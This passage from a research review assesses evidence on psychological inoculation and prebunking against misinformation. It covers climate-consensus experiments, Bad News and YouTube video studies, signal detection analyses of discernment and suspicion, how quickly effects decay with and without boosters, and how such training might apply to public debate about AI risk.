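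Van der Linden's experiment has replicated better, though not on every point. *Inoculating the public against misinformation about climate change* reports a replication with 792 people that was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The consensus message again raised perceived consensus, and so did an inoculation before the misinformation. But the inoculation did not protect people any better than the consensus message alone, which strengthens the suspicion that repeating the fact produced some of the original effect. Another preregistered replication did find that an inoculation protected the consensus message, so the question remains open.

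### Twenty posts in twelve countries

The largest test, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023), gave the least encouraging result. It tested six inoculations on 6,816 people. Disinformation here means false or misleading claims spread on purpose. The study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

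Each participant in the main groups read 20 real Twitter posts by opponents of climate action. Some posts attacked the science, for example by calling climate change a hoax, and others attacked climate policy as expensive or hypocritical. One group read the posts without an inoculation, and another read neither the posts nor an inoculation.

All six inoculations opened with a forewarning very close to van der Linden's, but then took different approaches:

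- The consensus text cited the 97–99% agreement among climate scientists.
- The trust text described the expertise and openness of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.
- The transparency text admitted that climate action is costly and its effects on quality of life uncertain.
- The moral text presented climate action as a duty to one's community and to later generations.
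- The accuracy text suggested asking how accurate each piece of information is.
- The positive-emotions text invited readers to think how good it would feel to act, for instance by cycling past a traffic jam.

Compared with people who saw no posts, those who read them without an inoculation came away feeling worse about climate action (δ = −0.33, which can be read like Cohen's d) and did less in a task that planted real trees (−0.24). The posts also weakened their belief in climate change (−0.16) and made them worse at telling true climate statements from false ones (−0.14).

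The inoculations prevented almost none of this. After all 20 posts, inoculated people felt about as negative towards climate action as people who had not been inoculated, and their beliefs and behaviour were no better. For nearly every outcome, the researchers could rule out a protective effect of 0.20 or more.

The posts lowered belief by only 0.16, so even an inoculation that prevented all of the damage would have fallen below the 0.20 threshold. The estimated effects are more informative than the threshold. For the consensus text, the plausible range for the effect on belief ran from −0.08 to 0.09, so the text probably prevented little more than half of the damage at best, and most likely almost none.

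The accuracy text was the only partial success. People who read it were better at telling true statements from false ones (0.17), but only because they got better at spotting false statements that argue against climate action. They were no better at spotting false statements on the other side, such as the claim that temperatures could rise by 20°C this century. A communicator who wants people to reject exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance would need more than this text.

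The researchers also asked people about their motivation to resist persuasion, which a forewarning is supposed to increase. Five of the texts raised this motivation by between 0.11 and 0.26, but the consensus text did not measurably raise it. That could explain why the consensus text failed, but not why the other five did. The moral text raised motivation most and still did not protect people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour.

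### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Van der Linden's large effects were on people's estimates of the percentage of scientists who agree about climate change. Spampatti and colleagues instead measured beliefs, feelings, judgement and behaviour, the kind of outcomes that hardly changed in van der Linden's experiment either. Both sets of results fit the idea that a consensus message changes what people think scientists believe, but little else in the short run.

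The inoculations also differed in how much they refuted. The consensus text in the 12-country study resembles van der Linden's general inoculation, which preserved only a third of the effect. None of the six texts contained facts comparable to those the detailed inoculation gave about the petition. The moral and positive-emotions texts did not answer a misleading claim, so on a strict definition they are forewarnings with an appeal attached. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, researchers also apply the word prebunking to warnings and labels that lack the core parts of an inoculation. Pooling such messages with full inoculations will make the method look weaker than it is at its best.

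A general text also has to counter many different claims. Only one of the 20 posts disputed the consensus outright, and half concerned climate policy. Learning that 97% of climate scientists agree doesn't help someone answer a post about electricity bills. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Spampatti and colleagues found no evidence that the inoculations worked better against posts on a matching theme.

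The number of misleading messages may matter more. Most experiments, including van der Linden's, use only one. When Spampatti and colleagues looked only at the first misleading post, five of the six inoculated groups felt more positive about climate action than the uninoculated group, by 0.10 to 0.17. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. If it is right, a short text offers slight protection that the next few misleading posts wear away, so it would do little for someone who sees dozens of them in an evening.

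The choice of misleading message can also distort a result. Spampatti, Brosch and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint of a smokescreen*, argue that findings from one untested example may not hold for others, and they collected 78 real climate statements for researchers to use instead. Van der Linden's team did test their petition beforehand, but they chose it because it was the most persuasive of six claims. An inoculation has more room to show an effect against a strong message than a weak one. The petition was also easy to refute in detail because its signatories included a Spice Girl, and many misleading claims have no such obvious flaw.

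*Combatting Climate Disinformation* (Christner, Merz and colleagues, 2024) compared the kinds of refutation directly in an experiment with 1,401 participants in Germany. Participants saw a post claiming that carbon dioxide is plant food, so more emissions would be good for world nutrition. Some also saw a correction, either before or after the post, that gave the facts, explained the faulty logic, or did both. All three corrections reduced false beliefs when they came after the post. When they came before it, only the logic explanation on its own worked.

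With about 175 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the facts. Still, the facts that corrected people when shown after the misinformation did not measurably help when shown before it. This may be because a fact means little to people who haven't yet seen the claim it answers, while an explanation of bad reasoning makes sense without the claim.

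## Inoculating against techniques: better judgement or general suspicion

Technique-based inoculation teaches a reasoning error without presenting a false claim that uses it. It assumes that people can use the explanation before they have met such a claim. This approach would suit arguments about AI, where nobody can yet check many of the claims. The main worry is that people who learn about tricks may start to see them in sound arguments too.

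### Games and short videos

The best-known inoculation game is Bad News, which runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. Players act as a producer of misinformation and learn six common techniques by using them, including impersonation and playing on people's emotions. Psychologists call this active inoculation because players help work out the refutation themselves. In passive inoculation, people receive the refutation from someone else, for example by reading a text.

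Later games follow the same pattern. Go Viral! deals with COVID-19, and Cat Park adds manipulated images and videos. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested a game about vaccines in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*. Henderson and Pallett (2026) reviewed these games in *Inoculation theory as a design approach to game-based misinformation interventions* and found that the games closely resemble one another and that researchers understand little about why they work.

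Early results were encouraging. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that playing the game Bad News lowered people's belief in fake news and made them more confident in their judgement. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that the game also helped against misinformation that had gone viral. However, participants in the 2022 study were recruited through the game's website, so they had already chosen to play.

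A video reaches far more people than a game because it takes 90 seconds and can run as an advert. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos they had made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One was the Star Wars video on false dichotomies, and the others covered emotionally manipulative language, scapegoating, ad hominem attacks (attacking the speaker instead of the argument) and incoherence (using arguments that cannot all be true). All the examples were humorous and non-political, so that viewers would not feel the video was attacking their side.

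Each of the first five experiments tested one video on nearly 1,100 Americans. Participants then saw ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar length and content. They rated how much each post used the technique, how trustworthy it was and whether they would share it. Discernment was the gap between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. The table shows how much each video widened that gap, as an effect size (d).

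| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The three smallest values, all 0.11 or less, are too small to distinguish from chance. A repeat of the emotional-language experiment a year later gave larger effects of 0.67, 0.44 and 0.34.

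The effects shrink from left to right. The first column partly measures whether people remember a definition they heard a few minutes earlier. Sharing is closer to what a campaign would want to change, and the videos had at best a small effect on it.

### The YouTube test

Van der Linden's book describes a YouTube campaign that used the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies. Roozenbeek and colleagues report that viewers could skip the adverts, though the book calls the slots unskippable, and that only about 967,000 of the 5.4 million people reached watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained, with four possible answers. The researchers compared the answers of 11,432 viewers with those of 11,200 similar users who had not seen the videos.

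Viewers did slightly better. The difference, measured as Cohen's h (an effect size for percentages, on roughly the same scale as d), was 0.13 for the false-dichotomy video, 0.05 for the emotional-language video and 0.09 overall. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect that would interest them. If about half of the people who hadn't seen the videos answered correctly, an h of 0.09 means four or five more correct answers per hundred people. At five cents a view, that is roughly a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique a day later.

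Even that small gain is uncertain. People who kept watching an advert they could skip may have been more interested in the subject than the comparison group. The effect also varied by headline: it was 0.21 for one that made readers choose between better schools and less street crime, and 0.01 for one about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers.

The researchers could ask each person only one question, so all six headlines they used contained a technique. Someone who had just watched the video about emotional language and then saw emotional language in every headline would always have answered correctly. The laboratory experiments did include neutral posts, but their measure of discernment has its own weakness, which is clear from the mathematics.

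### Separating discernment from suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discernment from response bias. The theory assumes that every post seems suspicious to the reader to some degree. Misleading posts seem more suspicious on average, but some sound posts seem more suspicious than some misleading ones. The reader flags every post whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal cut-off. Discernment depends on how much more suspicious misleading posts seem than sound ones, and response bias depends on where the reader puts the cut-off.

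Let H be the share of misleading items that a person flags and F the share of sound items that the person flags by mistake. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A person's d′ is 0 if they flag misleading and sound items equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling them apart. Their c is 0 if they miss misleading items as often as they wrongly flag sound ones. A negative c means they flag items readily, and a positive c means they flag them reluctantly.

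Suppose that, before training, a person flags 60% of misleading posts and 30% of sound ones. Then d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | Misleading posts flagged (H) | Sound posts flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After training, more suspicious | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| After training, better judgement | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

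In both cases the person catches 15 more misleading posts in every hundred, so the two would score the same on a test with only misleading posts. But the more suspicious person's d′ has hardly changed, because this person has lowered the cut-off for calling a post misleading and now also rejects almost half of all sound posts.

The harm from this extra suspicion depends on how much of what people read is misleading. In a feed of 100 posts with 10 misleading ones, it catches 1.5 more misleading posts on average and wrongly rejects 13.5 more sound ones. Most people already lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People usually judged well, rating true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results. But in 203 they made slightly more errors on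 true news than on false news.

Many researchers measure discernment as the gap between average ratings of misleading and sound posts, but this gap does not fully separate better judgement from general suspicion either. Someone who flags 19% of misleading posts and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of about 0.77 and a gap of 14 points. Someone who flags 65% and 35% has the same d′ but a gap of 30 points. An inoculation that only made very trusting people more suspicious could therefore widen the gap and seem to have improved their judgement.

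### The dispute over the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection to five earlier studies of Go Viral! and Bad News. Participants had rated each item on a scale, so the researchers could calculate H and F for every possible cut-off and plot them as a curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line. Better judgement bends the curve towards the top left corner, while greater suspicion only moves a person along the same curve.

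When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, and players called more of both false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do more harm than good, because failing to believe the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. People who reject sound evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the belief that 5G masts cause COVID-19 leads at worst to damage to some masts.

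Other results were similar. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with several changes. According to *Good News about Bad News*, the entry on that experiment in FORRT's online atlas of replications, all four teams found that the game lowered belief in false tweets and lowered belief in true tweets by the same or almost the same amount. The game's developers have also seen belief in true information fall. In an appendix to *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) report that people rated true headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

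*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the first large meta-analysis, pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants, including texts and graphics as well as games and videos. Inoculated people believed misinformation less (d = −0.36) and real information more (d = 0.20), which seemed to show better judgement rather than general suspicion. Their discernment also improved (d = 0.20), but only 12 of the 42 studies, from five articles, had measured it. For health misinformation alone, the gain in discernment was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance.

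*Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) documents serious errors in this meta-analysis, found by checking it against the original studies. At least 11 of the 26 studies behind the finding on real information, carrying 41% of the weight, measured something else and should have been excluded. At least 11 of the 31 entries on belief in misinformation were also wrong, and three sample sizes were implausible. Lu and colleagues also counted every video as active inoculation, although viewers do not work out any refutation themselves.

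The most reassuring result, that inoculation makes people more willing to believe the truth, is therefore unreliable. The critics' complaint about the discernment figure is milder. They say Lu and colleagues left out at least two studies that should have been included. But that figure is based on differences between average ratings, so some of it could still reflect a change in suspicion.

In a later review of the games and videos, *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026), the same critics point out that this research applies several recent extensions of inoculation theory at once. McGuire protected one belief against attacks on it, whereas a game like Bad News protects no particular belief, and its players learn by producing misinformation instead of defending themselves against it. McGuire's results are therefore weak evidence that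 the games work.

### Two re-analyses that disagree

Two larger projects have since gone back to data from individual experiments and calculated discernment and response bias separately. They reached opposite conclusions.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants using a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each experiment's result and the overall average together. Both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious in general. In the newsletter post *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier re-analysis.

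*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This type of analysis compares several interventions at once through their shared control groups. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in which people write letters to older relatives about misinformation did not improve the ability to tell true items from false ones, but all three made people more likely to call items false. Paying people for correct answers was the only intervention that improved this ability without changing their overall tendency to call items true or false.

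The totals are similar, but Simchon and colleagues' analysis contains far more evidence about inoculation, because all of its experiments tested it. The network meta-analysis covers any method of prebunking, and only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis had received an inoculation, according to its supplement, *Supporting Information for The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation*. Their d′ was 0.002 higher than the control group's, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144. A true gain at the top of that range would let the person in the example above catch about 65% of misleading posts instead of 60%, with no more false alarms. So the network meta-analysis found no gain from inoculation but cannot rule out a useful one.

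The increase in suspicion was also modest, at 0.104 on the scale of c, with a plausible range from 0.008 to 0.212. (The researchers count recognizing a true item as a hit, so a higher c in their results means more suspicion, the reverse of the formula above.) A shift of this size would lead the person in the example to flag about four more posts in every hundred, whether misleading or sound.

The analyses also treat people's answers differently. The network meta-analysis converted every rating to "true" or "false". On scales with a middle option, the researchers counted a middle answer as missing and then excluded anyone with missing answers, which removed 28% of participants overall. Inoculation studies often use seven-point scales, which have a middle option. The researchers' check on data from scales without one included no inoculated people, so the analysis doesn't show whether the exclusions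 changed the result for inoculation.

Simchon and colleagues' analysis is stronger evidence on games and videos because it includes far more of the relevant data. However, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote it, helped develop the methods it evaluates, so an independent team should repeat it.

The choice of test items probably explains part of the disagreement. In the video experiments, every manipulative post had a neutral counterpart without the technique that the video taught, so trained people had a good chance to show what they had learned. Other researchers use real headlines, some true and some false. Knowing the techniques helps less there, because manipulative language can appear in true headlines and be absent from false ones.

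Prebunking videos do not always improve discernment, even in favourable conditions. *Tune in to the prebunking network* reports an experiment with 1,583 people on videos about polarization, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three videos helped people detect manipulative posts, but only the polarization video clearly helped them tell manipulative posts from non-manipulative ones.

Another meta-analysis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, is larger than any of these, with 85,373 participants in 40 studies. It found that inoculation reduced belief in misleading content (d = 0.35) and willingness to share it (d = 0.23). But it measured responses only to misleading content, so it cannot show whether people's judgement improved.

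### Scrolling without a prompt

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers ask participants whether a post is manipulative or true, which nobody does when people look at their phones in everyday life. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people use what they have learned when nobody prompts them.

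The researchers ran four experiments, with 3,832 people in total, on Yourfeed, a research platform that imitates a social media feed and records how long people look at each post and whether they like or share it. They told participants to behave as they would on a real platform. Participants scrolled through part of the feed, watched either the emotional-language video from the YouTube study or an unrelated video, and then scrolled through the rest. The experiments differed in what the feed contained.

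| Experiment | Posts in the feed | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 120 real tweets | None |
| Study 3 | 80 real tweets | None |
| Study 4 | 80 invented posts using five manipulation techniques, and neutral versions | None |
| Study 5 | 54 invented posts using emotional manipulation only, and neutral versions | Less sharing of manipulative posts (d = 0.16) |

The video worked only when every manipulative post in the feed used the technique people had just learned about. Even then the effect was small, and people did not like the manipulative posts any less.

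The results with real tweets have another possible explanation. The experiments used software to measure how emotional each tweet was, but an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative. Someone who understood the video might have had no reason to avoid a moving post about a rescued dog. Study 4 does not have this problem because its posts included the manipulative ones from the original video experiments. The video still did not reduce sharing.

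Wang and colleagues tested one video about one technique, and a longer game might influence how people read for longer. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* that an Instagram campaign also had some success. But a simulated feed is an easier test than real life, where people are more distracted and saw the video hours or weeks earlier.

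People may also need a reminder to apply the lesson. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, found that inoculation made people better at telling accurate content from inaccurate content only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This may be because the video teaches people to notice a trick but doesn't prompt them to ask whether the claim is true.

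### Techniques on every side of the AI debate

Technique training also appears to be untested on messages about AI. It is attractive for this topic mainly because people on all sides use the same techniques. The invented examples below show how each technique could be used either to dismiss the danger or to exaggerate it.

| Technique | Dismissing the danger | Exaggerating the danger |
|---|---|---|
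| Ad hominem attack | People who warn about AI belong to a cult. | Anyone who doubts the danger is in the pay of the industry. |
| Incoherence | AI is too stupid to be dangerous, and so powerful that our rivals must not get it first. | Nobody can predict what AI will do, and it will certainly kill us all by 2030. |
| Emotional manipulation | Heartless regulators will let your child DIE waiting for an AI cure. | Heartless engineers are building the machine that will MURDER your child. |

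A video can teach these techniques with examples from films or cartoons without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. This is an advantage over fact-based inoculation, which requires settling that question first.

But neutral training can still affect the two sides differently, most clearly when it covers emotional language. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language is not always manipulative, and they needed a separate check to confirm that their test posts differed as intended. The calm sentence "AI could end human life" is frightening because of what it claims. Someone who has learned to treat fear as a sign of manipulation will probably flag sound warnings more often than sound reassurances, which seldom frighten anyone.

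Training about ad hominem attacks has a similar difficulty. It is unfair to reject an argument because one dislikes the speaker, but it is reasonable to mention that a chief executive will profit if people believe a claim. Viewers of a 90-second video may not learn the difference.

False dichotomies look like the best subject for a first attempt. The video about them had the largest effects both in the laboratory and on YouTube, and the error lies in the argument's logic, not its tone. But some choices do have only two options, such as whether a government requires a licence for a powerful AI model, and people should not learn to reject every statement that presents such a choice.

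People who correctly spot a manipulative technique still learn little about the danger. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that their manipulative posts did not have to be false. A campaigner who claims that the world must ban AI or die is using a false dichotomy, but AI may still be dangerous. Training should therefore teach people to set the technique aside and look at the evidence, much as Pennycook and colleagues' prompt did.

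An experiment on AI would need four kinds of post: manipulative warnings, sound warnings, manipulative reassurances and sound reassurances. It should mix them with unrelated posts in a feed, as Wang and colleagues did, and calculate d′ and c separately for warnings and reassurances, because pooling them could hide increased suspicion of sound warnings. Suppose that before training, people flag 60% of manipulative posts and 30% of sound posts, for both warnings and reassurances. After training, they flag 75% of manipulative posts of both kinds and still flag 30% of sound reassurances, but they now flag 45% of sound warnings. The pooled d′ would rise from 0.78 to about 0.99, and the training would look like a success, although people had become better judges only of reassurances and merely more suspicious of warnings.

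## How long the protection lasts

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of the inoculation. A campaign cannot choose when its audience will see a misleading claim, so it needs protection that lasts for weeks or months. Fewer researchers have measured protection over that long, and most of them find that it fades, fastest at the start. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites an earlier intervention whose effect fell from d = 0.95 to 0.28 within a week. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, found that effects lasted only if researchers repeated the intervention or kept testing people.

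The effects of other methods also fade. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still improved people's beliefs two weeks later, but the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. An hour of face-to-face media literacy training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The short duration of inoculation's effects is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer debunking.

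### Forgetting the lesson or losing the motivation

The decay has two main explanations. On the motivation account, the sense of threat that the warning created wears off, and people stop defending their belief. On the memory account, people forget the refutation.

The two accounts imply different advice for campaigners. If protection fades because people lose motivation, a new warning should restore it, even without an explanation. If people are forgetting what they learned, they need to hear the explanation again, and the warning is optional.

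Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested both accounts and a combined account, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory then determines how long they stay protected. Their five experiments involved 11,759 Americans. They answered questions about how motivated they were to resist misinformation and took a 12-question test on what the inoculation had taught them.

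The experiments tested a text, a game and a video. The text inoculated people against the climate petition described earlier, and the outcome was their estimate of the scientific consensus. The game was Bad News, and players rated the reliability of misleading posts. The video was a 30-second version of the one on emotional language, which an earlier experiment in the series had found as effective as the full version. Viewers rated manipulative and neutral posts. Some people also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the effect sizes compared with people who received no inoculation.

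| Format | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | could be chance | could be chance |
| Video | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and only a little more over the next three weeks. This pattern matches an ordinary forgetting curve and contradicts McGuire's idea that protection builds for a while before it declines.

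However, some of the text's lasting effect may just be memory of the 97% figure, as in van der Linden's original experiment. The inoculated group read that figure on the same page as the refutation, while the control group sorted words.

The game's effect was just as strong at first but faded faster. Its groups averaged only 135 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect. Maertens and colleagues suggest that one specific claim is easier to remember and later recognise than a set of six techniques.

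### What the boosters restored

The video experiment compared three boosters, which is the most direct way to separate the two accounts. One group rewatched the original video. Another watched a threat booster, which had emotional music and a warning about manipulation but did not explain how the manipulation works. A third watched a memory booster, which repeated the explanation without the music or the warning.

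After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the memory booster, 0.26 with the threat booster and 0.25 with the repeated video, compared with 0.23 with no booster. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the memory booster's advantage over no booster is too large to be due to chance. The other two boosters added almost nothing.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long the protection lasts depends mostly on memory. The text experiment supports this, because some protection remained after a month even though inoculated people were by then no more motivated than the control group.

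However, the case against the motivation account is weaker than it looks, because the threat booster did not raise people's motivation (d = 0.02). The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if a campaign restored motivation.

Some results don't fit the memory account well. Watching the original video again improved people's memory of the lesson slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 against 0.27), but it hardly improved their judgement. The booster for the game, a five-minute extra chapter, also improved memory without any measurable gain in judgement. People who remembered more also resisted better, but the researchers could not randomly assign how much people remembered, and attentive people may simply do well on both tests.

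A separate team in Poland found further evidence that forgetting alone does not explain why the protection fades. In *Do the protective effects last?*, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 441 people on the tendency to keep relying on a false claim after someone has retracted it. Giving people an alternative explanation reduced this tendency, and adding a forewarning or an inoculation reduced it further at first. Over the next seven days, people went back to relying on the false claim, although they still remembered the correction. The evidence was clearer for the forewarning than for the inoculation, where two statistical methods gave different answers.

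Remembering a lesson probably helps, but people also have to apply it, and they mostly failed to do so in the feed experiments by Wang and colleagues.

### How a test prolongs the effect

The video's effect lasted 29 days in the experiment with boosters, but in an earlier experiment it was no longer distinguishable from chance after two weeks. The most likely reason is that everybody in the later experiment rated posts twice, straight after the video and again at the end, whereas separate groups in the earlier one rated posts either at once or two weeks later. Maertens and colleagues think the first rating worked as a booster.

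Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, found that people who rated posts straight after watching a video were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones 48 hours later (d = 0.42). People who first rated posts after 48 hours did no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment with a game gave very similar results and indicated that rating posts straight away strengthens people's memory of the lesson. With 503 and 673 participants, the two experiments could have missed an effect as small as the one that Roozenbeek and colleagues measured on YouTube a day after the adverts.

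*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), an older paper on Bad News, shows the same pattern over a longer period. The effect stayed stable for at least three months when researchers tested players at regular intervals. In a repeat without the regular tests, it was no longer statistically significant after two months. The samples were small, at 151 and 194 people. A third experiment ruled out that players were just remembering their earlier answers.

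The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues for the American Psychological Association reports that the effects of inoculation last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. The three-month figure appears to come from the Bad News experiment, in which the "reminders" were tests. Most people who see a campaign advert will never take such a test, so the figure may not apply to them.

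The evidence suggests that adding a quiz to a campaign's advert would help the people who answer it, but on Instagram, fewer than 1% of the people who saw such a quiz answered it.

### When participants drop out

Experiments that last a month lose participants. In the text and game experiments, about 47% of people had left by the end of the month. In the video experiment with boosters, 2,220 of the 5,703 people who took part on the first day completed every stage, a loss of about 60%.

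People who return for a follow-up may differ from those who drop out. The average age in the final sample was 53, compared with about 46 in the other two video experiments, which recruited from the same panel with the same age quotas. Older people seem to have been more willing to come back.

A made-up example shows how this can distort a result. Suppose 1,000 people watch a prebunking video, and half pay close attention while half barely listen. The gains below are how many more misleading posts, out of 100, each group spots than similar people who have not seen the video.

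| | Attentive | Inattentive | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Gain at once | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Gain after a month | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| People who come back | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The true gain has halved, from 15 to 7.5. But the researchers can measure only the 400 people who return, and 320 of those are attentive. The average gain among all 400 is (320 × 15 + 80 × 0) / 400 = 12, so the video seems to have kept 80% of its effect when it has kept 50%.

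Researchers usually check whether the inoculated and control groups lost similar numbers of people. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, those losses differed by less than 10 percentage points. That check would not catch the problem here, because the control group could lose the same kinds of people. Comparing the returning participants with their own earlier results helps more. In the example, their gain on the first day was 18, so they have kept 67% of it, which is closer to the truth but still too high.

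Maertens and colleagues estimate that the video kept 78% of its effect without a booster, but they compare the effect among the 2,220 people who stayed with the effect among all 5,703. The true figure could be lower, or it could be higher if the people who benefited most were the ones who left.

### Five months on Instagram

The longest-lasting effect comes from the Instagram campaign by van der Linden and colleagues. They showed a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation to 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom in February 2025. The advert's weakened example of manipulation was an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, viewers saw a poll with another invented headline and chose between two answers about the technique it used. The researchers ran the poll again in July.

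| Poll | Saw the video | Control group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 59.6% correct (403 people) | 38.2% correct (403 people) | 21.3 |
| July 2025 | 66.4% correct (244 people) | 44.0% correct (432 people) | 22.4 |

These differences are far larger than the improvement on YouTube, and they did not shrink in five months. The researchers suggest that a single technique is easy to remember.

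The comparison is weak, however. Instagram's advertising system does not allow random assignment, so the researchers used birth months and put people born in April, July and October in the control group. This would have been a good substitute if they had polled everyone born in the other months, but they polled only those who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of the people it reached. People who watch half an advert about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than people who scroll past it, and the control group includes both.

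The other results also suggest that the groups differed from the start. Video viewers were more than twice as likely as the control group to answer the poll, and about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues count the clicks as a benefit of the video, but they could equally mean that the viewers were already more likely to engage with adverts.

The absence of any decay is suspicious for the same reason. In the controlled experiments, inoculation lost much of its effect within days unless people took a test. The first poll probably didn't serve as that test, because the researchers think it unlikely that the same people answered both polls. A learned skill should therefore have faded at least a little, but if people who watch an advert to the halfway point were different to begin with, that difference would remain. The video may well have taught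 people something, but the study cannot show how much of the 22 points the video caused.

Like the YouTube quiz, the poll could not separate recognition of the technique from general suspicion, because its only headline contained the technique. The control group also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something about the question led people to the wrong answer.

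Even if the whole difference were real, the campaign's overall effect would be modest. If the 88% who did not watch half of the video learned nothing, a gain of 21 points among the others would average about 2.6 points across everyone reached. But the advert cost only $8.25 per thousand showings. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study.

### Years of news about AI

A campaign about AI risk would have to work for years, but the most reliable evidence covers about a month. Those experiments also test the effect of time more than that of repeated exposure to new claims. In the text experiment, people read one misleading petition just before they answered. People who follow AI will see new claims every week, and in the 12-country climate study any early protection seemed to disappear after the first few misleading posts.

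Regular boosters are the obvious way to maintain protection. At the Instagram price, showing a short advert once a month to a million people would cost about $100,000 a year, although most of them would not watch it properly. Maertens and colleagues expect that forgetting may level off after enough repetitions, as it does with other things people learn, but they have not tested this for inoculation.

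Repetition does not help if the lesson itself goes out of date. The fact-based message suggested at the start of this report cites company leaders' calls for a slowdown, so it would become inaccurate if those leaders changed their minds. A refutation that relies on what AI systems can or cannot do may be accurate only until the next model comes out. Remembering the lesson then does harm, because people keep repeating an outdated claim and opponents can use the mistake to discredit the campaign.

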